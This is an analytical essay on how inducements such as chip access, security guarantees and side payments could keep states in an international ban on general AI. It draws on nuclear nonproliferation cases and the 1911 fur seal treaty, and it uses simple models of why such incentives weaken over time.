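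China would gain the right to buy American chips that it cannot buy now. Since Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, this could be a valuable offer. But as Gan's model implies, the chips would also make a Chinese breakout faster, so the more of them the United States sold to China, the more inspection it would need.

China would probably keep its own chip industry as insurance. American supply would then be worth only the difference between what China could buy and what it could make. If China got 10 units of value a year with American chips and 3 without them, it would lose 7 by breaking the ban, but only 2 if Huawei improved enough to provide 8. The United States could ask China to limit its own production in return for imports, but after the experience of 2019 China would be unlikely to agree.

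The United States depends on foreign suppliers too. If it broke the ban, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could in principle stop making its chips or supplying the machines and materials needed to make them. This is one of the few material threats anyone could make against it. But all four rely on American military support, so they would probably hesitate to carry it out.

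## Security guarantees in exchange for restraint

Protection by a stronger state could be an inducement to stay in a ban on general AI. A government may want the technology mainly for defence, because it fears that a rival with general AI could break into its military networks, find its submarines or invent weapons it cannot counter. Money does little to ease that fear. If a state received $10 billion a year for its restraint, and its rival then built general AI in secret and demanded territory, the payments would not help the state keep that territory, and they might also stop.

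A payment gives a state more to lose if it breaks the ban. A believable guarantee also reduces the temptation to break it, because a protected state has less need of the technology. According to Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees have decided that nuclear weapons were essential to their security. If the same is true of general AI, guarantees could satisfy many weaker states but not the United States or China.

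### Four kinds of protection

| Kind | Example | What the provider must do in a crisis | How the provider can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to attack | Russia's promise to Ukraine in 1994 | Hold back | By attacking |
| Promise to defend | The US treaty with South Korea | Risk a war for another country | By ending the treaty or failing to act |
| Troops or weapons on the ground | American forces in South Korea | Fight with forces already there | By moving them out |
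| Shared defensive technology | Missile defences, help with cyber security | Keep up supplies and updates | By stopping them, though the recipient may keep the equipment |

A promise not to attack is easy to give, but the recipient has to trust the state it fears. A promise to defend brings in a third party. The recipient may doubt that its protector would really fight, and the protector may worry that the recipient will drag it into a war. Stationing the protector's troops in the recipient's territory eases the recipient's doubt, because an attacker would have to fight them from the start.

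### Do guarantees reduce nuclear weapons programmes?

Miller (2016) notes in *Article Review 50* that 12 of 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. But the United States tended to protect states that were in danger, and these had the most reason to want a bomb. This selection effect makes guarantees look less effective than they were, although selection can make NPT membership look more effective than it was.

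Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, compared many countries statistically and looked closely at South Korea's decisions over roughly two decades, beginning in the late 1960s. They found that guarantees significantly reduce states' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, tested three kinds of commitment separately and found strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons on a state's territory reduce its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. Reiter also points out that a threatened state may refuse to host such weapons for fear of being drawn into another state's war.

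Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, disagrees about troops. Case studies of West Germany, Japan and South Korea suggest that allies judged American promises largely by how many American soldiers were nearby, and became interested in nuclear weapons when they expected those soldiers to leave. The two findings may be compatible. A country that has hosted troops for decades may take them for granted but still be alarmed by a sudden withdrawal. Troops also tend to go to the most threatened countries, which would hide some of their effect in a statistical comparison.

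The measures that reassure an ally may also differ from those that deter its enemy. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) finds that an alliance with a nuclear power prevents armed conflict better than nuclear weapons stationed locally. So a treaty might deter an enemy and still leave the protected government nervous. An AI ban would have to address that nervousness, because the protected government decides whether to build general AI.

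### Protection with a threat attached

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that reassurance is often not enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. A threatened state can never be certain that its protector will defend it, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and a bomb. The protector must therefore threaten to withdraw its protection if the state builds a bomb, and promise to maintain it if the state does not. This should work only if the state depends heavily on its protector's forces.

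Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The country had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and physical access to American nuclear weapons through NATO, yet its leaders were still interested in a bomb. By Gerzhoy's account, they gave up on one only when the United States combined threats with assurances. Miller finds this convincing but asks how much reassurance a protector has to offer. German interest revived when the United States dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, which suggests that troops and consultation had not been enough.

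Lanoszka objects that if fear of abandonment makes an ally want nuclear weapons, threatening to abandon it should make it want them more. A 2023–24 survey of 110 foreign policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries offers some evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 in scenarios where the United States abandoned their country or withdrew its forces, but only to 2.18 if the United States threatened to abandon it unless it spent more on defence. So a conditional threat seems to increase support for nuclear weapons, but less than abandonment or withdrawal does. The threat in the survey concerned military budgets, though, and one aimed directly at a weapons programme might work differently.

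#### South Korea

In August 1969 President Nixon told South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, that the United States would not reduce its commitments in the region. The next year Nixon's government announced that it would withdraw a division, cutting American troops in the country from about 61,000 to 40,000. Park's government was shocked, partly because it had sent some 50,000 soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam and thought this would keep American troops in Korea. Park's government began a nuclear weapons programme in 1972. The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed, which is Lanoszka's best evidence that troops mattered more than those weapons.

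The United States discovered the programme in late 1974. The Ford administration threatened to block finance for a South Korean nuclear power plant, pressed other countries to withhold technology, and avoided any further troop cuts. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975.

It is less clear that the United States threatened to end its alliance with South Korea, as Gerzhoy's theory would suggest. Lanoszka finds no document recording an unambiguous threat to do so, and the strongest accounts come from interviews many years later. A British ambassador's note does record an American threat to cut off economic aid and remove US nuclear weapons. Lanoszka attributes South Korea's restraint mostly to its dependence on American finance and reactor technology. If he is right, the case is better evidence for linking restraint to several benefits at once than for threatening abandonment.

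The settlement soon came under strain. Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election after promising to withdraw all American forces from South Korea. That same month Park reportedly told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully, "without making much noise". Carter wanted to warn Park that building nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but the threat was weak because he already planned to remove the troops. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal plan. Even so, South Korean scientists carried out plutonium research in the early 1980s that broke the country's agreements with inspectors.

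#### Taiwan

Taiwan had been an American treaty ally since 1954. When Nixon began to improve relations with China, Taiwan had reason to wonder how long American protection would last. In 1972 American intelligence concluded that Taiwan wanted the ability to make and test a nuclear device, and that its new Canadian research reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

Declassified documents in Burr (2007), *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, show that the United States secretly confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in 1976 to stop work on extracting plutonium, but inspectors found more suspicious activity within months, and in 1978 they saw signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme. Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

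In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an American informant, disappeared. American officials then found a facility for handling radioactive fuel, and made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor. Lanoszka credits this success more to intelligence than to sanctions. A ban on general AI might also need intelligence, since Taiwan kept pursuing nuclear weapons for about two decades even though it depended on the United States and admitted American inspectors.

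Taiwan lost its defence treaty with the United States in 1979, when Washington recognised the government in Beijing. So a protector may end a guarantee for reasons that have little to do with the recipient's conduct. An AI ban led by the United States and China would need the help of Taiwan's chipmakers, but Taiwan might fear that Washington would trade away its security for Chinese cooperation.

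### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and 176 intercontinental missiles remained in Ukraine. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT, and the United States, Russia and Britain gave it security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money to dismantle the missiles.

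The three governments promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it, to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine, and American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" could suggest a military obligation like NATO's. Russia could also veto Security Council action, which was the main remedy in the text.

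In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for consultations, but Russia refused to attend. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion, and Western governments sent large amounts of weapons and money but did not send troops to fight. Russia had broken the memorandum. The memorandum required little of the United States and Britain, and they had arguably done more than it required.

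Ukraine never had full operational control of the nuclear weapons on its territory, which is the usual objection to the common view that it should have kept them. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine could not easily maintain the warheads without Russian help. The missiles were also designed to hit another continent, so they would have been poorly suited to deterring a neighbour. Ukraine did have physical custody and skilled missile engineers, so it might have gained control in time, but Russia and the United States would both have tried to stop it. Ukraine therefore gave up a chance to build its own deterrent more than a deterrent that already worked. Most members of an AI ban would likewise be giving up a chance to build general AI more than a system they already had.

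Later governments may not care much about that distinction. A European diplomat quoted in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* (2026) says European officials privately agree that "Ukraine would not have been attacked if it had nuclear weapons". Nobody can test this belief, but it makes it harder to persuade states to accept any written promise. South Korea, which has a defence treaty and American troops, has not been invaded since the Korean War ended in 1953. So the better lesson may be that states should ask for a stronger guarantee than Ukraine received.

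### How allies saw American guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Stronger guarantees have also lost some of their credibility. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, writes that many of America's friends no longer regard it as a reliable protector, and blames the Trump administration's more transactional approach to security and trade. Dalton finds at least some public debate in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine about acquiring nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, ties the German debate to the Russian threat and the strength of the American commitment to NATO. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, predicted that allies would "diversify to hedge against uncertainty".

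In April 2026 The Economist asked Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whether American allies and Iran's neighbours were privately discussing nuclear weapons. He replied, "These discussions are being held." Interest has therefore risen, though discussion is far from a weapons programme. Dalton expects any ally that tried to build a bomb to face years of possible sabotage, sanctions or attack before it had an arsenal that could survive.

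American opinion has shifted a little too. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026) interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about letting allies acquire nuclear weapons. Half opposed the idea, but 19 said views of it had become more positive over the past five or ten years. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" it. If the United States came to accept allied nuclear weapons, allies would no longer believe the kind of threat Gerzhoy describes.

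Doubts about American security guarantees come at a bad time for an AI ban. A government that doubts American protection against Russian tanks or North Korean missiles is unlikely to rely on it against a secret AI project. A new guarantee might need visible commitments from the start, such as troops, shared intelligence or a joint command.

### Who could protect a state from a rival's secret general AI?

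A nuclear guarantee can work even if nobody notices the enemy's weapons programme, because a state that builds a bomb in secret still has to fear retaliation for using it. General AI might remove that fear, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could perhaps disable the forces that would retaliate. If the state lost control of its system, there would be no government left to deter. So a guarantee against general AI would have to work mostly by stopping the project before it succeeded.

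The guarantor would have little time to act. Dalton notes that nuclear weapons take several years to develop, test and manufacture, but in the main example of Gan's model, a secret AI project would need only a year at the start of a pause and less time later. In that time the guarantor would have to find the project, convince its own leaders that the evidence was good enough, and act. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of finding the project in time, a 70 percent chance of deciding to act if it does, and an 80 percent chance of succeeding if it acts. The guarantee would then work only about a third of the time.

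The United States and China could together protect most members against a project in a third country, because they would have the best intelligence and overwhelming force. The MIRI draft already lets any member take Protective Actions, but a right to act is a weaker guarantee than a duty to act on another member's behalf. Such a duty would help small states that could do nothing on their own.

A state that fears one of the two leaders is harder to protect. Only the United States could plausibly protect Japan from a secret Chinese project, and only China could offer the same protection against an American one. The guarantor would have to threaten a nuclear-armed country and, if it had kept the ban, would have no general AI of its own to fall back on. Its promise would be believable only if it was in danger too. It probably would be, since a Chinese superintelligence would threaten the United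 States as well as Japan. In that respect, an AI guarantee is more credible than a promise to fight over a distant border.

Nobody could guarantee the security of the United States or China, because no state is stronger than they are and an international body would have no army able to coerce either of them. Each would have to rely on inspecting the other. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that great powers have never submitted to monitoring as intrusive as what regional powers accept for nuclear technology.

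The United States and China would also each keep their nuclear arsenals under the ban. That could make restraint easier, just as nuclear weapons made it easier to renounce biological ones. But the arsenals would be reassuring only as long as AI could not help an enemy find or disable them. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a RAND workshop which suggested that even near-term AI could undermine nuclear stability between countries such as these two. Their most useful security promise to each other might therefore be not to use permitted AI to find or disable each other's missiles, submarines and command systems. This would be difficult to verify, because tools that monitor shipping or whales could also track submarines.

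### Defensive AI as a guarantee

Some researchers propose that leading states share defensive AI, so that others feel less need to develop their own advanced systems. Possible offers include tools that find and repair software weaknesses, early warning of missile launches, and better detection of biological attacks. A recipient could run some of these itself, without having to trust a protector to fight for it. This might appeal particularly to countries that cannot get a defence treaty.

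The main objection is that defensive tools can also be used to attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used drug-discovery AI to search for toxic molecules. In a few hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many predicted to be far more toxic. A tool that finds a flaw in a country's own software can find the same flaw in an enemy's. Missile defences can also help an aggressor, because they protect it from retaliation after it strikes first.

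Providers could reduce this danger by sharing the results and keeping the tool. A software patch protects the country that installs it without revealing how to find other flaws. But once the provider publishes the patch, others can use it to work out the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed the patch. The provider could instead run the tool on its own servers to examine the recipient's systems, but it would then learn where they were weak. Few governments would let a rival do that, and some would hesitate to let an ally do it.

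Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy. A state that handed over its best defensive software might reveal which attacks it knew about, including ones it hoped to use. So it would probably share older or weaker tools, and the recipient would know that.

Some defences, such as disease surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment, carry much less risk because they are hard to use as weapons. But sharing them also protects the provider, which would be reluctant to withdraw them. They would therefore do more to calm a member's fears than to punish a breach.

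Even the best shared defences the ban permits might be nearly useless against a superintelligence, the danger that worries members most. The ban would hold these defences below the level of general AI, while a secret project would be trying to go beyond it. They could protect a member from ordinary cyberattacks and perhaps slow down an early general system, but the member would still need to know that inspectors could find a secret project in time.

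## Direct payments for abstention: fur seals, North Korea and Iran

Governments have sometimes paid another state not to do something. These side payments can be money, goods, technology or relief from a penalty. Four powers used them in 1911 to protect the fur seals of the North Pacific, and the United States and its partners used them in nuclear deals with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015, but all three agreements have ended.

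| | Fur seals, 1911 | North Korea, 1994 | Iran, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gave up | Hunting seals at sea | Making plutonium | Most uranium enrichment |
| What it received | A share of the skins taken on land | Fuel oil and two promised reactors | Relief from sanctions |
| Who could stop paying | The owners of the breeding islands | The United States and its partners | Mainly the United States |
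| How long it lasted | Almost 30 years | Eight years | Just over two years before the main payer left |
| Why it ended | Japan withdrew | A disputed breach | The United States withdrew |

### A share of the sealskins

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands and spend much of the year at sea. The United States owned the largest breeding grounds, on the Pribilof Islands off Alaska, and Russia and Japan owned smaller ones. Hunters on land could spare the females, but hunters at sea, many of them Canadian or Japanese, could not. They killed many pregnant females, and many of the seals they wounded escaped or sank, according to NOAA, the American ocean agency. By 1912 the Pribilof herd had fallen to about 216,000.

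In July 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to ban hunting at sea, except by indigenous people in canoes. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* set out the payments:

- The United States and Russia each gave Canada 15 percent and Japan 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands every year.
- Japan gave the United States, Canada and Russia 10 percent each of the skins from its own small herd.
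- The United States advanced $200,000 to Britain and $200,000 to Japan, and recovered the money by keeping some of their later skins.
- The United States guaranteed Canada and Japan at least 1,000 skins each a year, or $10,000 each if it stopped the hunt. It owed nothing if its herd fell below 100,000.

The shares applied to the value of the skins as well as their number, so an owner could not hand over only the worst ones. For the last ten years of the treaty's initial 15-year term, Russia and Japan also had to kill a minimum number of seals unless their herds became too small. This kept them from avoiding payment by not hunting. All four powers closed their ports to sea hunters and refused to import skins that lacked an official certificate.

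The economist Scott Barrett argues in *The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation* (Barrett 2003) that the payment came out of a surplus created by the ban itself. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives a similar explanation. The ban ended a wasteful way of hunting and left the harvest to the countries that owned the breeding grounds and had good reason to look after them.

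Suppose, with invented numbers, that while hunting at sea continues, Canada and Japan each earn 10 a year from seals and the United States earns 20. After a ban, the herd recovers and the United States can earn 100 a year by hunting on land. It gives 15 each to Canada and Japan and keeps 70. All three are better off, and no taxpayer has to fund the payments. If Japan went back to sea, it might earn 40 in the first year, 25 more than its share, but the herd would collapse and Japan would earn 10 a year again. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 5 a year from then on would cost Japan 45, more than the 25 it gained, so it does better to stay in the ban.

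A share of the harvest also grows with the herd. In 1956, when no treaty was in force, the Pribilof harvest reached a record of almost 96,000 skins. A 15 percent share would have been about 14,400 skins, far above the guaranteed minimum of 1,000.

FAO quotes a 1984 judgement that, of the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970, only the fur seal treaty made much difference to the state of the world's wildlife. But this treaty needed only four signatures, which made free riding easier to prevent.

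#### Why Japan left

Japan complained for years before it withdrew. In July 1926 its ambassador in Washington argued in *The Japanese Ambassador (Matsudaira) to the Secretary of State* that seal numbers had risen from about 140,000 to 840,000 and that the treaty had achieved its purpose. He said about 400,000 seals were now feeding near Japan and damaging its fisheries. Japan wanted limited hunting at sea or a much larger kill on the Pribilofs.

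The United States refused to hold a conference because it did not recognise the Soviet government and would not sign anything with it. Joseph Grew, then a senior State Department official, also doubted the complaint. In *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Grew) of a Conversation*, he recorded telling a Japanese diplomat that the Alaskan herd apparently did not go near Japan.

In October 1940 Japan gave the required 12 months' notice that it would leave the fur seal treaty. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1940) reports that Japan offered to sign a new treaty that would allow hunting at sea, hold the total number of seals at 850,000 and end the sharing of skins. In a later telegram with the same title, Grew suggested two other possible motives: large profits, and revenge for the American decision to end a commercial treaty. But American import rules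 would probably keep out skins taken at sea, which limited the profits. If revenge was part of the reason, a trade dispute contributed to Japan's withdrawal from a treaty that was working.

War between Japan and the United States began within weeks of the treaty's end, and the Pribilof herd kept growing. It grew from about 200,000 to about 1.5 million in roughly 40 years, or around 5 percent a year, according to NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961). In 1957 the same countries signed a new treaty that restored the 15 percent shares and lasted until 1984. If a member broke it and the others could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the treaty in nine months. FAO thinks this threat was credible because a country gains little by abstaining once others have resumed hunting seals at sea.

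### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its decision a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The crisis ended on 21 October 1994, when North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze a 5-megawatt reactor and a plutonium extraction plant at Yongbyon, and stopped building two larger reactors. It also agreed to eventually dismantle them all.

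In return, an international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build two 1,000-megawatt reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that North Korea was also promised 50,000 tons of oil in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year from 1996 until the first reactor was ready. The United States also promised steps towards normal relations and a formal assurance that it would not attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

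The freeze began at once, but the reactors fell behind schedule. The first was due in 2003, but builders broke ground only in August 2001 and poured the first concrete a year later. By then the first reactor could not have started operating before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, and the Congressional Research Service expected both reactors to take until well beyond 2010.

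In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. They said North Korea had admitted it, which North Korea denied, though it later acknowledged such a programme. In November KEDO's board decided to stop the oil shipments. In December North Korea said it would restart its reactor and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of the required notice in 1993.

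#### Who broke the deal?

President Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had "honored its side of the agreement" and that North Korea had enriched uranium while the deal was in force. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* sets out the legal argument that both countries had pledged to keep the Korean peninsula free of nuclear weapons. When KEDO cancelled the reactors in 2006, it also blamed North Korea.

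Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, puts more of the blame on Washington. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of his book *Hinge Points*, the Bush administration wrecked the framework when it could have used it to settle the dispute over compliance. Some officials had wanted to end it. John Bolton, then responsible for arms control at the State Department, later called the uranium intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". Harrison (2005), in *Did North Korea Cheat?*, questioned the accusation itself, although North Korea's later admission weakens that argument. North Korea had its own complaint about American promises. In 2002 Bush placed it in an "axis of evil", and a leaked Pentagon review listed it as a possible nuclear target.

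Both accounts can be largely right. North Korea probably did break its promise, and the American response still made matters worse, because the United States gave up a working freeze on plutonium to punish a less advanced uranium programme. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin 2021) estimates that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. These figures are very uncertain. American intelligence thought in 2002 that North Korea probably already had at least one weapon.

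### Sanctions relief for Iran

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran also cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 for ten years, and shipped some 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

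Iran's payment was mostly sanctions relief. In January 2016 the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions, so Iran could sell more oil and use money frozen in foreign banks. Such relief costs the provider little, because much of the money already belongs to the recipient. But it is available only to countries already under sanctions, so an AI ban could not offer it to most countries.

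In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began to restore its sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. The European governments stayed in, but this did Iran little good because their companies stopped trading with it rather than risk losing access to American banks and customers. The United States was thus able to cancel, on its own, most of what six countries had promised Iran.

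Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages from July 2019. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had around 440 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That month Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

Under the Iran deal, any member that accused Iran of a serious breach could bring back the UN's sanctions after 30 days, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran, Russia and China called this illegal. A similar rule could be useful in an AI ban, since under the MIRI draft the United States or China could block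 an inspection of itself. But Iran had no comparable way to make the United States resume its payments, and could respond only by enriching more uranium.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran still took part in the NPT's review conference that spring as a party to the treaty, although some members of its parliament had called for withdrawal. It therefore remains legally bound not to build a bomb, but inspectors have lost much of their ability to check whether it complies.

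### Does paying reward threats?

North Korea was offered two reactors after it threatened to leave the NPT, while most members that had kept their promises got nothing comparable. Victor Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator, and Henry Sokolski called the arrangement "blackmail" in a debate collected in the Nautilus Institute's *Assessing the Agreed Framework* (1997). Gilinsky found it odd that arms controllers were pleased with a deal that rewarded the treaty's worst offender. He said the deal had also made it harder to object when Russia wanted to sell similar reactors to Iran.

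The cost of rewarding a threat depends on how many other governments copy it. Suppose a new nuclear state would do 20 units of harm, and a payment of 5 prevents it. The payment is worthwhile if it happens once. But if three more governments start programmes they would not otherwise have wanted, and each also collects 5, the payments total 20 and cancel the benefit. There is little evidence that other governments copied North Korea, perhaps because it also endured years of isolation. An AI programme could be easier to use as a threat because data centres have legal uses. A government could build one, hint at a large training run, and still have a valuable asset if nobody paid.

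History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* argues that the deal was not blackmail. It compares a blackmailer to a man who threatens you with a baseball bat, and says North Korea handed over the bat. This is only partly convincing, because North Korea kept its frozen reactor and used fuel and was able to take the bat back within weeks.

Wit, Poneman and Gallucci (2004) argue in *Lessons From The Agreed Framework* that a government offered only rewards will conclude that the other side is desperate and raise its demands. All three worked on North Korea policy in the Clinton administration, and Gallucci led the talks. In 1994 the United States combined its offer with a military build-up in South Korea and a campaign for UN sanctions, so North Korea had something to lose by refusing. They also warn against linking too many subjects. The Clinton team put plutonium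 first and resisted pressure to settle missiles and conventional forces in the same deal, because negotiations tend to stall when every issue depends on the others.

The seal treaty avoided the problem differently, by fixing the shares for 15 years. Japan could not get a larger share by threatening to send out its ships. An AI ban could also set payments by a fixed formula, based on population or computing capacity, for example, on a date before the negotiations began. A government that started a new project after that date would not receive a larger payment for it. But a fixed formula would leave members with nothing extra to offer a state that became dangerous later.

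### Either side can stop first

A payment for abstention has no natural end, so each side has to trust the other every year. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) argues that when states must enforce a treaty themselves, side payments alone hardly change how much cooperation they can sustain. Payments shift the enforcement problem, because members must then make sure that the payers pay. Barrett considers this the harder task in the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund.

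The order of the steps also matters. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea did not have to dismantle anything until late in the construction of the reactors, and full inspections could wait until shortly before the key nuclear parts arrived. Gilinsky and Sokolski wanted North Korea to dismantle its plants as construction progressed. If it would not agree to that then, they saw little reason to expect it to agree later, when it had two new reactors and the United States had less leverage.

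Howard Diamond of the Arms Control Association replied that the United States had received its main benefit first, because North Korea had stopped making plutonium before Washington paid for any oil. He added that North Korea would get little more than heating oil and concrete buildings until it had satisfied the inspectors. Diamond was right that the early exchange favoured Washington, but the slow schedule also left North Korea with its old plants intact when the deal collapsed.

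Exchanging in smaller steps reduces what either side can lose. If two states exchange things worth 100 to each in a single step, the one that moves first risks 100. With ten equal steps, it risks 10 at a time. Members of an AI ban could remove chip clusters this way, with a payment after each shipment. They could not divide the promise not to start again, because it has to be kept long after the last chip is removed.

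### Compared with no deal

All three payments eventually failed to keep some party in the agreement, but that does not make them bad bargains, because they should be compared with what would have happened without them. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded that without the Agreed Framework North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. History News Network cites an American intelligence estimate that its programme could have been producing enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year by then. These figures must assume that North Korea would have finished its two larger reactors, which it might not have done. But eight years of oil would still have been cheap if it prevented far fewer weapons.

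Without the 1994 deal with North Korea, there might have been war. Wit and colleagues confirm that the United States considered a strike on Yongbyon. Iran's case partly shows how outcomes differ with and without a deal, because Iran kept to the limits while sanctions relief lasted and raised uranium enrichment well past them after the relief ended.

Critics can fairly reply that a tougher negotiator might have got dismantlement sooner, so the deal should not be compared only with having no deal. A delay is also less useful if the payer does nothing with it. Eight years without general AI could be extremely valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control it, but otherwise members would have paid to meet the same danger later.

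### Would a ban on general AI produce anything to share?

The owners of the islands could count the skins that the sealing ban produced, give another government 15 percent of them at the end of the season, and withhold them if it stopped cooperating. The main benefit of an AI ban would be a lower chance of catastrophe, which can't be divided and handed over like skins. Members also couldn't withhold it from a country that stopped cooperating, because a country that pays nothing is as safe as the rest while the ban holds.

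Avoiding a risk can still justify a payment, just as a household buys fire insurance without expecting a profit. A government that thought the ban removed a 1 percent annual chance of losing $20 trillion should be willing to pay up to $200 billion a year. But because the ban would generate no revenue, the legislature would have to fund the payments in every budget, and a new government that put the chance at 0.05 percent would pay no more than $10 billion a year. The owners of the seal islands did not have to rely on such an estimate because they could see the herd growing.

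A ban would make the recipients safer too, so those that fear uncontrolled AI may need little or no payment. Recipients that doubt the danger are harder to keep in the ban because they see little value in avoiding it.

Some of the benefits of an AI ban could be financial, because it would save part of the large sums that companies and governments now spend to keep ahead of one another. But the savings would go to the companies' investors, who would also have lost the profits they hoped for. Governments would have to tax these investors to pay anyone else.

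Permitted computing looks more promising. If members capped the production of AI chips, as the MIRI draft allows, the right to use them would become scarce and valuable. Members could auction that right or charge a fee for it, then divide the income by a fixed formula. If permitted computing sold for $300 billion a year, a 5 percent fee would raise $15 billion. As with the sealskins, the income would depend on the ban, and members could cut off the share of a state that broke it. But hospitals, laboratories and businesses that use tool AI would pay the fee, so it would mostly move money from one group to another, whereas the recovery of the seal herd created new wealth.

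The amount might be enough for countries that could not build general AI soon, but not for the United States or China. Canada and Japan could earn more from a share of a healthy seal herd than from hunting a ruined one, so the payment could replace what they gave up. No fee on tool AI could compensate a government that believed it was close to building general AI and could control it.

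## Why inducements weaken over time, and what slows the loss

None of the three payment deals lasted 30 years. A ban on general AI might have to, so an inducement that satisfies a member in the first year would also have to satisfy it in the thirtieth. The argument that it will not do so runs as follows:

1. The temptation to break the ban grows.
2. The inducement's value does not keep pace.
3. Providers lose the will to supply it.
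4. Members can still leave.

If the first two premises are true, the temptation to leave the ban eventually becomes stronger than the inducement to stay. The third premise makes this happen sooner, and the fourth means that a member can act on the change when it happens.

### A worked example

Suppose an inducement is worth 10 a year to a member and the temptation to leave is worth 5. The member stays for now, but how long staying remains the better choice depends on how fast each value grows.

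| Inducement's yearly growth | Temptation's yearly growth | Years until they cross |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 10.5 |
| −5% | 10% | 4.7 |
| 3% | 5% | 36 |
| 10% | 10% | Never |

The crossing time is the logarithm of the starting ratio divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the growth factors. In the first row this is ln(10/5) / ln(1.10/1.03). Growth rates matter more than the size of the initial inducement. Doubling the inducement to 20 would delay the first crossing by 10.5 years, but halving the temptation's growth rate would delay it by about 25 years.

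The comparison leaves out punishment. If sanctions took another 5 a year from a state that left, the first crossing would come after 14.8 years. Sanctions also harm the states that impose them, so the sanctions may not last.

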